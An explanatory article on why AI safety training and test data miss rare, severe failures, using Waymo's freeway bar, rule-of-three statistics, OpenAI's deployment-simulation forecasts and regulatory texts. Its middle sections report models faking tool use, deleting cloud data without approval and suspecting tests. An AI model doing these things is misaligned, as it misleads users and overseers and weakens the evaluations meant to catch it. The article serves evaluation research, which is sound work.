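# Coverage of rare, high-stakes inputs in AI safety training and evaluation data

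## What is a coverage requirement, and which inputs are in the tail?

A coverage requirement is a rule stating which inputs, and how many of each, an AI model's training or test set must contain. A common requirement is that the data resemble ordinary use. A data set can meet this requirement and still contain almost none of the unusual or extreme cases in which a failure would do the most harm.

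The driverless taxis of Waymo, an American company, are a current example. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Then, on November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, an article by San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

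Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas and stopped it in all five. Waymo also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that at the end of November Waymo still had no final remedy for closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries.

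The crash figures and the freeway bar are compatible for two reasons. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets only, because it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car drives among road workers and happens not to hit them, and none of the eleven incidents was a crash.

### Basic terms

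The input distribution is how often each kind of input reaches a system in use. For a taxi service, customers largely set it by where they ask to go. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, or 34%, and the Atlanta area for 8.6 million, or 3%. A representative sample contains each kind of input about as often as it appears in use. A thousand miles picked at random from Waymo's record would include about 340 from Phoenix and 32 from the Atlanta area. Representative sampling is the most direct way to learn how often a system fails in use, because the failure rate in the sample is itself an estimate of the rate in use.

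A stratum is a named group of inputs, such as all driving in one city, that testers sample and report separately. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and found a crash rate 68% lower overall. By city, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so it is weak evidence either way, but a reader who saw only the overall figure would have assumed that the cars did better than people there.

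Severity is how much harm a failure does, regardless of how often it happens. Of the vehicle collisions Waymo reported to the federal regulator, 41% changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour, which usually means dents and scratches. Waymo had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, and 0.01 with serious injury or death. Even 271 million miles are too few for Waymo to compare fatal crashes separately.

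Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, such as trying to talk a chatbot into giving instructions for a poison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats red teaming as a kind of examination that needs a written test specification with four parts: a list of attack categories, a minimum number of items in each category, a target spread of difficulty, and a scoring rubric. The chapter calls these minimums "coverage requirements". Their purpose is content validity, meaning that the items represent the whole domain the test is about.

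Coverage and difficulty are separate entries in that list because a test can include enough items on a topic and still be too easy. Suppose a specification demands 200 items on privacy leaks. A team can meet it by writing 200 blunt requests for a stranger's home address, which most models refuse. Stanford AIMS Lab compares such a test to a mathematics exam made up of arithmetic. The team has used only the easiest and most familiar examples in the category, and has learned little about how the model handles a patient, well-disguised attempt.

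### Four things that people call "the tail"

In statistics, the tail of a distribution is the end where observations are few. Writers on AI safety use the word for at least four things, and a rule that deals with one can miss the others.

Rare inputs are kinds of situations that seldom arise, such as a freeway lane closed for night work. Whether an input is rare depends on where and how people use the system. Snow is a rare input for Waymo's fleet but would be routine in Minneapolis. The cities where Waymo operates get no appreciable snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark includes driving in it.

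An extreme value lies far from the middle of the scale for a single variable. Deep flooding, for example, is an extreme value of water depth on a road, and cars hardly ever meet it, though they meet damp surfaces and puddles all the time. Rivers notes that flooding led to an earlier Waymo recall in 2026. Extreme values are often rare, but not always. A body weight of one kilogram is extreme among all hospital patients but common in a ward for premature babies. A value outside the range that the data or the design allowed for is an out-of-range input, and the system may have no sensible way to respond to it.

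An unusual combination of values can also be out of range, even when each value is common on its own. For example, police cars, slow traffic and open stretches of freeway are all common, but a patrol car moving slowly with open road ahead and traffic bunched up behind it means that nobody may pass. Checking one variable at a time will not reveal such cases. With ten variables of five levels each, five test cases can include every level of every variable if the first sets all ten to their lowest level, the second sets all ten to the next, and so on. But there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations.

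Rare outputs are a separate problem from rare inputs, because an ordinary input can produce them. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. A prompt's failure probability is the chance that one response to it is a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading a single response can be. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models in plain words, without the trick phrasings known as jailbreaks. They first took one response per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. They then drew 10,000 responses per request at random. An automated judge scored all the responses for harm. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it responded once to each, and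 at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it responded 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The 74% is a share of requests, not a failure rate. If a prompt's failure probability is p, the chance of at least one failure in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A prompt that fails on average once in 10,000 responses has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 tries. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a similar example, in which a 1% per-try failure probability becomes a 98% chance of at least one failure over 392 tries, and warns against comparing one-try and many-try figures as if they measured the same thing. The experiment shows that a single safe answer is poor evidence of a zero failure probability, which only repeating the same prompt could reveal, not testing more kinds of prompt.

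### Rare is not the same as severe

Rarity and severity vary independently, so there are four pairings, and driving supplies an example of each.

| | A failure does little harm | A failure does great harm |
|---|---|---|
| Common input | Parking in a tight street: the car scrapes a bumper | Crossing an intersection: the car hits another from the side |
| Rare input | A street closed for a film shoot: the car waits and the rider is late | A freeway lane closed for night work: the car drives in among the workers |

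Some rare inputs, such as film shoots and late riders, matter too little to justify much testing, and a developer who gave every rare input equal attention would spend most of the budget on low-stakes cases like these. The most serious failures can also occur on common inputs. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance as its cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 15 for its cars. Because nearly every trip includes intersections, a representative sample tests them thoroughly without a special rule. Such a sample falls short only in the high-stakes tail, the bottom right-hand cell of the table, where it includes few cases or none.

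### Expected harm

A short formula puts frequency, failure and severity together. Divide the inputs into strata, and for each stratum s let f be the number of inputs that arrive in a day, p the share of them on which the system fails, and h the average harm that one such failure does. Then

expected harm per day = Σₛ fₛ × pₛ × hₛ

where Σ means adding up over all strata. Angell and colleagues use the first two factors when they point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. Their count gives every harmful output the same weight. The factor h lets some failures weigh more than others.

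A hypothetical health assistant that receives a million requests a day illustrates the effect the third factor can have. The numbers are invented, and one unit of harm is the nuisance of a wrong answer to a trivial question.

| Stratum | Requests per day (f) | Failure rate (p) | Harm per failure (h) | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 990,000 | 1% | 1 | 9,900 |
| Questions about a normal dose | 9,900 | 1% | 50 | 4,950 |
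| Overdoses in progress | 100 | 20% | 10,000 | 200,000 |

The overdose stratum makes up one in ten thousand requests but accounts for 93% of the expected harm. The overall failure rate is 1.002% in the table and would be 1.000% if the assistant handled every overdose correctly, so a developer watching only that rate could not tell whether the overdose failures had been fixed. A representative test of a thousand requests probably wouldn't help either, because it would include only 0.1 overdose requests on average.

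The result depends heavily on h, which is a judgment. If a mishandled overdose counted for 495 units instead of 10,000, that stratum would contribute exactly as much as the everyday questions, and at any lower weight it would contribute less. People can reasonably disagree about such weights, and about the formula's assumption that one disaster counts the same as many small harms that add up to it. The sum also includes only the strata that someone has thought to name.

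Different tails affect different terms in the formula. A rare input makes f small. A rare output to an ordinary input makes p small, though f may be very large. Neither kind of rarity affects h.

### What a requirement can be anchored to

Whoever writes a coverage requirement has to choose what decides which inputs go in. There are four main choices.

Under a frequency-based coverage requirement, the dataset must match the input distribution. An example is "test trips shall reflect the trips that riders take." The big advantage of this approach is that it gives a realistic estimate of everyday performance.

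Under a range-based coverage requirement, the data must include cases across a stated range of values, such as every speed from zero to 65 miles per hour. The range includes the extremes if engineers take it from the design limits, but not if they take it from their logs and discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of values as outliers. The resulting set can still be described as covering "the full range".

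A severity anchor defines the requirement by harm, for example "at least 300 cases in which a failure could kill someone, however seldom they occur." Someone must judge the harm before any failure has happened, and may have to invent the cases. The set deliberately includes a larger share of dangerous cases than real use does, so the failure rate on it is not the failure rate in use. The set also needs harmless cases because, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a model that refuses every sensitive question, including legitimate ones, will do well on a test that measures only refusals.

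The remaining choice is known failures, with a rule such as "every type of incident from the past year shall appear in the test set." This rule guards against repeats if the new cases resemble the recorded ones, but they may not. For example, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones on May 18, 2026, and the state regulator told KQED that restrictions and corrective actions followed. In late July the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways after a software update for road closures and construction (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). By October they were entering closed lanes again. Construction closures differ in their cones, signs, lighting and lane layout, so a developer can know about a failure and train against it without having covered the situations in which it occurs.

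"Typical data" here means data that a team selects by frequency, or by a range of values taken from common cases. Both methods select on f alone, so a stratum with a small f drops out of the set however large its p and h are.

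## Why does a sample of typical inputs say so little about the worst failures?

A random sample of a thousand requests to the hypothetical health assistant would probably include no overdoses in progress. Larger samples help, but they must be very large to catch rare failures. The short calculations below show why, and OpenAI's recent forecasts of its own models' behavior, based on more than a million real conversations, give an idea of how much a very large sample can help.

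### The rule of three

Suppose a developer tests a model on n inputs, picked at random from real use, and sees no failures. Let p be the true failure rate. Each input has a 1 − p chance of passing. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that could still plausibly give a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

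(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, zero failures in n independent trials give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. After 300 trials with no failures, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

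Regulators require drug companies to use the rule when a side effect never appears in their trials, with 3/n as the upper limit on the side effect's risk, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drug safety. The rule also works for subgroups such as an age band, but n is the size of the subgroup. If a trial has 3,000 patients, 60 of them over 80, and nobody has a stroke, the upper limit on the stroke rate is 0.1% for patients overall and 5% for those over 80.

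For an AI system with billions of uses, even a very low upper bound on the failure rate allows many failures. A test of one million prompts with no failures gives an upper bound of three in a million, which over ten billion prompts would be 30,000 failures. The true number could be far lower or even zero. According to the drug-safety review, companies also use the rule to state how common a side effect is when it was discovered only after the drug went on sale, which can make the side effect look more common than it is.

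Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a hypothetical case in which only one in every hundred million prompts is likely to get a chat model to help with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 million random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum instead study how to extrapolate from the test to failures it did not contain.

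OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model the company released that September, describes a real case of zero failures. OpenAI gave the model 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work, and an automated monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. The monitor never gave the highest rating, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such ratings on similar tasks could still be as high as one in 18,000.

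### When the bound is too optimistic

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the inputs come from the same distribution as future use, and that the grader detects every failure. Test sets often violate all three assumptions, and the true failure rate can then be higher than 3/n.

A thousand prompts that reword the same ten questions are closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, because a clean result then limits only the failures the grader can detect. A test set from last year's users provides little evidence about a feature the company added last month.

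Repeated responses to one prompt also provide evidence about that prompt alone. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three responses per prompt from several models, to match the depth of standard safety tests. All three responses were safe for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. Most of the failures came from a small group of prompts, some of which failed all three times. The approximation 3/n is inaccurate for such a small n, but solving the original equation gives an upper bound of 63% on a prompt's failure rate after three safe responses, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer more often than not could still pass.

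A test that finds no harmful answers is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a safer model and a more dangerous one are to produce such a clean result. Suppose the dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the safer one to 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so it hardly helps to tell the two models apart.

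At those lower rates, a developer would need about 4,600 clean prompts to raise the odds of having the safer model rather than the dangerous one tenfold. If both rates were a hundred times lower again, the developer would need about 460,000. Kaur concludes that current public tests are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Two groups and one pass rate

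The rule of three applies to tests that find no failures. Most tests find some, and their overall pass rate can hide a large change in the failures that matter most.

Imagine a system that handles routine cases and emergencies. Emergencies make up only 0.1% of use, but the system fails on them more often, and each failure does a thousand times as much harm. In a random sample of 10,000 cases, the averages would be:

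| | Routine cases | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 9,990 | 10 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 20% |
| Failures | 99.9 | 2 |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm | 99.9 | 2,000 |

Emergencies account for about 95% of the expected harm and 2% of the failures. The overall pass rate is 98.98%.

Now suppose that an update raises the failure rate on emergencies from 20% to 50% and changes nothing else. Expected harm becomes 2.4 times as high, but the pass rate drops only to 98.95%. In a sample of 10,000, the update adds three failures to an average of about 102. Nobody would notice three more, because the total typically varies by about ten between samples by chance.

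A large enough sample would reveal the change. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would need about 1.8 million random cases from each version of the system to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With a separate test of emergencies, about 40 emergency cases from each version would be enough. These figures do not depend on how severe the failures are, because every failure counts equally in a pass rate.

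The developer could instead add up the harm in the sample, counting 1,000 for each failed emergency. This gives the right answer on average, but any one sample can be far off because the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failed emergencies it happens to contain. About one in seven samples of 10,000 would contain none, and the estimate would then be about 21 times too low. A sample with four would give an estimate nearly twice the true value.

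Even if the system handled all ten emergencies correctly, the result would not be very reassuring. Ten trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate in emergencies, and the other 9,990 cases add no information about that rate.

### Ranges that look complete

Requiring a spread of values instead of a typical mix doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because a range that covers nearly all values of each variable can still leave out most inputs.

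Suppose that 20 numbers describe every input, for example the speed of a car, the rainfall and the width of the lane. Engineers set the test range for each number to the middle 95% of its values in their logs. If the 20 numbers vary independently, the chance that an input lies within all 20 ranges is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

About 64% of inputs therefore lie outside the range on at least one variable, and 26% lie outside on two or more. The share grows quickly with the number of variables:

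| Number of variables, each covered to 95% | Inputs outside at least one range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

For 95% of inputs to lie within all 20 ranges, each range would have to cover about 99.7% of its variable's values.

Real variables are rarely independent. Heavy rain, poor visibility and slow traffic tend to occur together, which concentrates unusual values in fewer inputs. If all 20 variables took unusual values on the same inputs, only 5% of inputs would have any unusual values. If no input had more than one unusual value, every input would have exactly one, because 20 times 5% is 100%. The 64% figure is therefore an illustration, and engineers would have to measure the share in their own data.

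Many inputs outside the tested range are also harmless. A lane slightly wider than any in the test set is unlikely to cause a self-driving car to make an error. But 95% coverage of every variable does not mean 95% coverage of inputs.

A representative sample does better here because it includes inputs outside the ranges as often as they occur, but it still contains few inputs that are unusual in many ways at once. With 20 independent variables, only about 26 inputs in 10,000 would lie outside the middle 95% of values on five or more of them.

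### The best case for representative sampling

The strongest evidence in favor of representative samples comes from OpenAI's work on a method called Deployment Simulation. The company described the method on June 16, 2026, in an announcement titled *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave the full results the next month in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

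The method replays old conversations with an unreleased model. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation through that message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI has not seen before. AI graders with fixed instructions then count each known kind, and that kind's share of the replies is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. After release, the same graders count misbehavior in real conversations, so OpenAI can check the forecast.

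Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, traffic from other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. The sample therefore represents a large part of ChatGPT use, but not everything people do with the models.

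They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a web search.

For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

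### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a misbehavior is 10 in every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

One successful prediction was the rate of false statements about tools, such as an invented search result. GPT-5.2 made them in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. With that forecast, a developer would have known before release that the rate would roughly triple.

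The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because it is easier to fix software than to correct for changes in what users ask.

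For nine kinds of harmful content, OpenAI compared the forecasts with its usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremist content. Every model scored perfectly on those prompts, so the test did not show that the true rate was changing.

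Difficult prompts are also a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model gave a disallowed reply to 17.8% of the challenging prompts on harassment. Using replayed conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies in ordinary use would potentially break the same policy, before any other safeguards. The first figure is about 300 times the second. OpenAI chose the challenging prompts because models did badly on them, so a high failure rate was expected.

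The simulation did not clearly beat a much simpler forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The simple forecast was hard to beat because many of GPT-5.4's rates were similar to GPT-5.2's. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8.

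The categories whose rates change matter most, and a forecast of no change can never predict those changes. The simulation does well on these categories, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change, so it cannot tell whether a particular forecast is for one of them. For calculator hacking, a forecast of no change would have been 11.0 per 100,000, much closer to the true rate than the simulation's 1.7.

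### Finding problems that nobody was looking for

A random sample of real conversations can reveal a new problem, which a test of known problems cannot. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues simulated that model's release and found that their automated audit would have exposed the behavior in advance, even if nobody had thought of it and written prompts to provoke it.

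This was one success, in hindsight, and the behavior was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The team calculated that this result ruled out only new kinds that occur in more than about one reply in 35,000, and only if the audit never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample.

Real conversations also look less like tests, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort its own conversations into real use and tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conversations from traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

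Replays are harder to make realistic when a model works as an agent, because its actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate those systems' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with another model as judge. At first the judge mistook the simulated work for the real in 11.6% of pairs. After they gave the simulator more information, including the code as it was at the time, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

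Later results were less clear. When OpenAI simulated internal use of GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Because the original work came from a mix of models, OpenAI puts more weight on the judge, which mistook the simulated work for the real work in 42.6% of pairs. Even so, the suspicion makes good behavior in the simulation somewhat weaker evidence of good behavior in real use.

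The same simulation was large enough to compare two models on a fairly rare problem, using the same 54,218 tasks for both. The monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher, for actions such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 tasks (about one in 1,600) for GPT-6 Astra and 73 (about one in 740) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance.

### Can outsiders do the same?

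Only OpenAI has access to most ChatGPT conversations. To find out whether an independent tester could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations.

The forecasts were worse but still useful. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat's users were talking to much older models, so the difference gives some idea of how much an outdated sample reduces accuracy. However, WildChat's data comes from ChatGPT and may be a worse guide to other companies' models.

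### Failures below the floor

OpenAI says Deployment Simulation cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The study had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models, so a behavior at that rate would appear about once in each sample. At the same rate, ten billion messages would contain 50,000 cases.

Forecasts become unreliable well before that point. For extremist content, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies, which is two or three in a sample of 200,000. The true rate was 4.6 per 100,000, about three and a half times as high.

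For rarer failures, OpenAI recommends keeping adversarial tests, red teaming and other work aimed at specific severe risks. Its comparison lists traditional tests as the better choice for rare but severe risks. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling.

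Kaur's calculations support the case for targeted tests. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safer one, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely with the safer model. If the dangerous model answers 0.1% of ordinary prompts harmfully and the safer one 0.05%, a tester would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful answers to get equally strong evidence. Kaur chose these attack success rates for illustration, and real attacks may separate models less well. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both models provides no evidence about which one the tester has.

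Developers also need targeted tests for situations that no past conversation contains. If a new model can control a computer and the old one could only chat, people will give the new one tasks that they never gave the old one. A sample of old conversations will not include those tasks, however large it is.

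## What do current rules and standards ask test data to cover?

Four documents show how regulators and engineers have approached coverage: Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, draft guidance on medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles. None of them sets a minimum number of rare, dangerous cases, but some come closer than others. In the table, an edge case is a situation where some condition has a rare or extreme value.

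| Document | Main basis for coverage | Edge cases | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Frequency | No mention by name, but developers must look for gaps in their data | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA draft guidance | Frequency, with results by subgroup | Developers should check that automatic filters do not discard difficult cases | Non-binding draft |
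| EASA concept paper | Range | Developers should test edge cases and inputs from outside the expected range | Non-binding guidance, with formal rules at the proposal stage |
| ISO 21448 | Severity | Developers must look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet listed | Voluntary standard |

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and ..." in view of the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must reflect the place and setting of that use.

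Article 10's requirement is mainly based on frequency. The word "complete" could support a stricter reading, since a health assistant will eventually receive a message about an overdose, and a test set without any such messages is arguably incomplete for the assistant's purpose. But Article 10 does not define "complete", and the phrase "to the best extent possible" gives developers a lot of discretion.

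Developers must also examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, and identify gaps that prevent compliance with the Act. The duty to find gaps is somewhat circular, because a missing kind of case counts as a gap only if some part of the Act requires it. Article 9 may supply that requirement, since it obliges developers to identify reasonably foreseeable risks and to test their systems. A regulator could argue that the two articles together require a test set to include cases of every foreseeable serious risk, though neither article states this directly.

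Developers do not yet have to comply. An amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start, and postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the duties now start on August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standardization committee time to publish standards on how to comply. The amendment did not change the phrase "sufficiently representative", but those standards could turn it into something a tester can check.

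### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers show how their test data represent the intended use population, meaning the patients the device is designed for. The relevant characteristics include disease severity, other illnesses, age, sex, height, weight, the equipment that collected the data, and settings such as intensive care. The agency suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

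The FDA also recommends reporting results separately for subgroups (strata), because good performance in some can hide poor performance in others. However, if a manufacturer makes no specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks only for an effort to include "reasonable numbers" of patients from it, not necessarily enough for a statistically reliable result. For example, if a test on 30 patients produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

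The draft also warns that test data can lose difficult cases when a device automatically rejects poor-quality inputs, such as blurred photographs, because the rejected inputs may be the hardest ones. In an invented example, two apps use the same model to detect a skin disease in 1,000 photographs. App A rejects 200 photographs and is right about 760 of the other 800, or 95%. App B rejects only 50 and is right about 855 of the other 950, or 90%. App A scores higher only because it rejects more of the hard cases. The FDA recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected input as an error, which lowers App A's score to 76% and App B's to 85.5%.

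Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's draft guidance was still not final at the start of October 2026, but that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months. An earlier FDA list had placed it in the second tier. Even a final version would be advice, and manufacturers could use another approach.

Severity may play a larger part in the FDA's approach to generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use it. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the FDA would classify devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea and wants it to inform how much evidence manufacturers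 must provide. Such a rule would require more evidence for riskier devices, but not necessarily more high-stakes cases in their test sets.

### EASA's concept paper

Aviation regulators start from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a driverless taxi, the domain might specify road types, speeds and weather. The idea came from the car industry, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), which adapts it to aircraft.

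The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, sets objectives for companies that seek approval for a machine-learning system. Objective DM-08 says the company should confirm that both the domain and the data sets are appropriate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the method EASA expects companies to use, which includes "coverage of the whole ODD [operational design domain] by the test data set" with the necessary "completeness and representativeness".

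Completeness and representativeness require different test data. A representative test set has the same mix of conditions as real use, while a complete one covers every part of the domain. If a domain has 1,000 combinations of conditions and one of them occurs once in a million trips, a representative sample of 10,000 trips has only about a 1% chance of including that combination. A set with one trip for each combination includes it, but at a thousand times its real share, so the overall failure rate on that set is a poor estimate of the rate in use. A company that needs both can keep two test sets, or use one and correct for the oversampling.

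EASA is also the most explicit of the regulators about unusual inputs. Under objective LM-12, tests of a model's stability should include both edge cases and corner cases, the latter being cases where several conditions take unusual values at once. Objective LM-13 covers adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for systems that process images. It also includes tests with inputs from outside the expected distribution and with adversarial inputs designed to disrupt the model.

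Tests from outside the domain matter because the company itself proposes the domain. A carmaker that leaves snow out of its domain can have a complete test set with no snow, but it can still start snowing during a trip.

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is still revising it. EASA released a proposed third issue on June 3, 2026, for a ten-week consultation. It covers further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. According to EASA, a separate proposal dated November 10, 2025, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications that would apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit the specifications to each area of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA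 (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and suggested that authorities ask whether a company's evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

These rules and standards leave open how a company should show that its data are complete enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA had commissioned research on the problem, and the MLEAP consortium published the results in its *MLEAP Final Report* in May 2024. The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and tried the most promising methods on aviation data. Several were useful, but none gave a clear measure of completeness or representativeness, and all needed careful interpretation by experts.

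### Counting what is missing: the VerticalCAS study

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a stricter method. They divide each variable into intervals called bins, list every combination of bins, and remove the combinations that are physically unreachable or not critical to safety. They then count how many of the remaining combinations contain at least one test case. The test set is complete only if all of them do.

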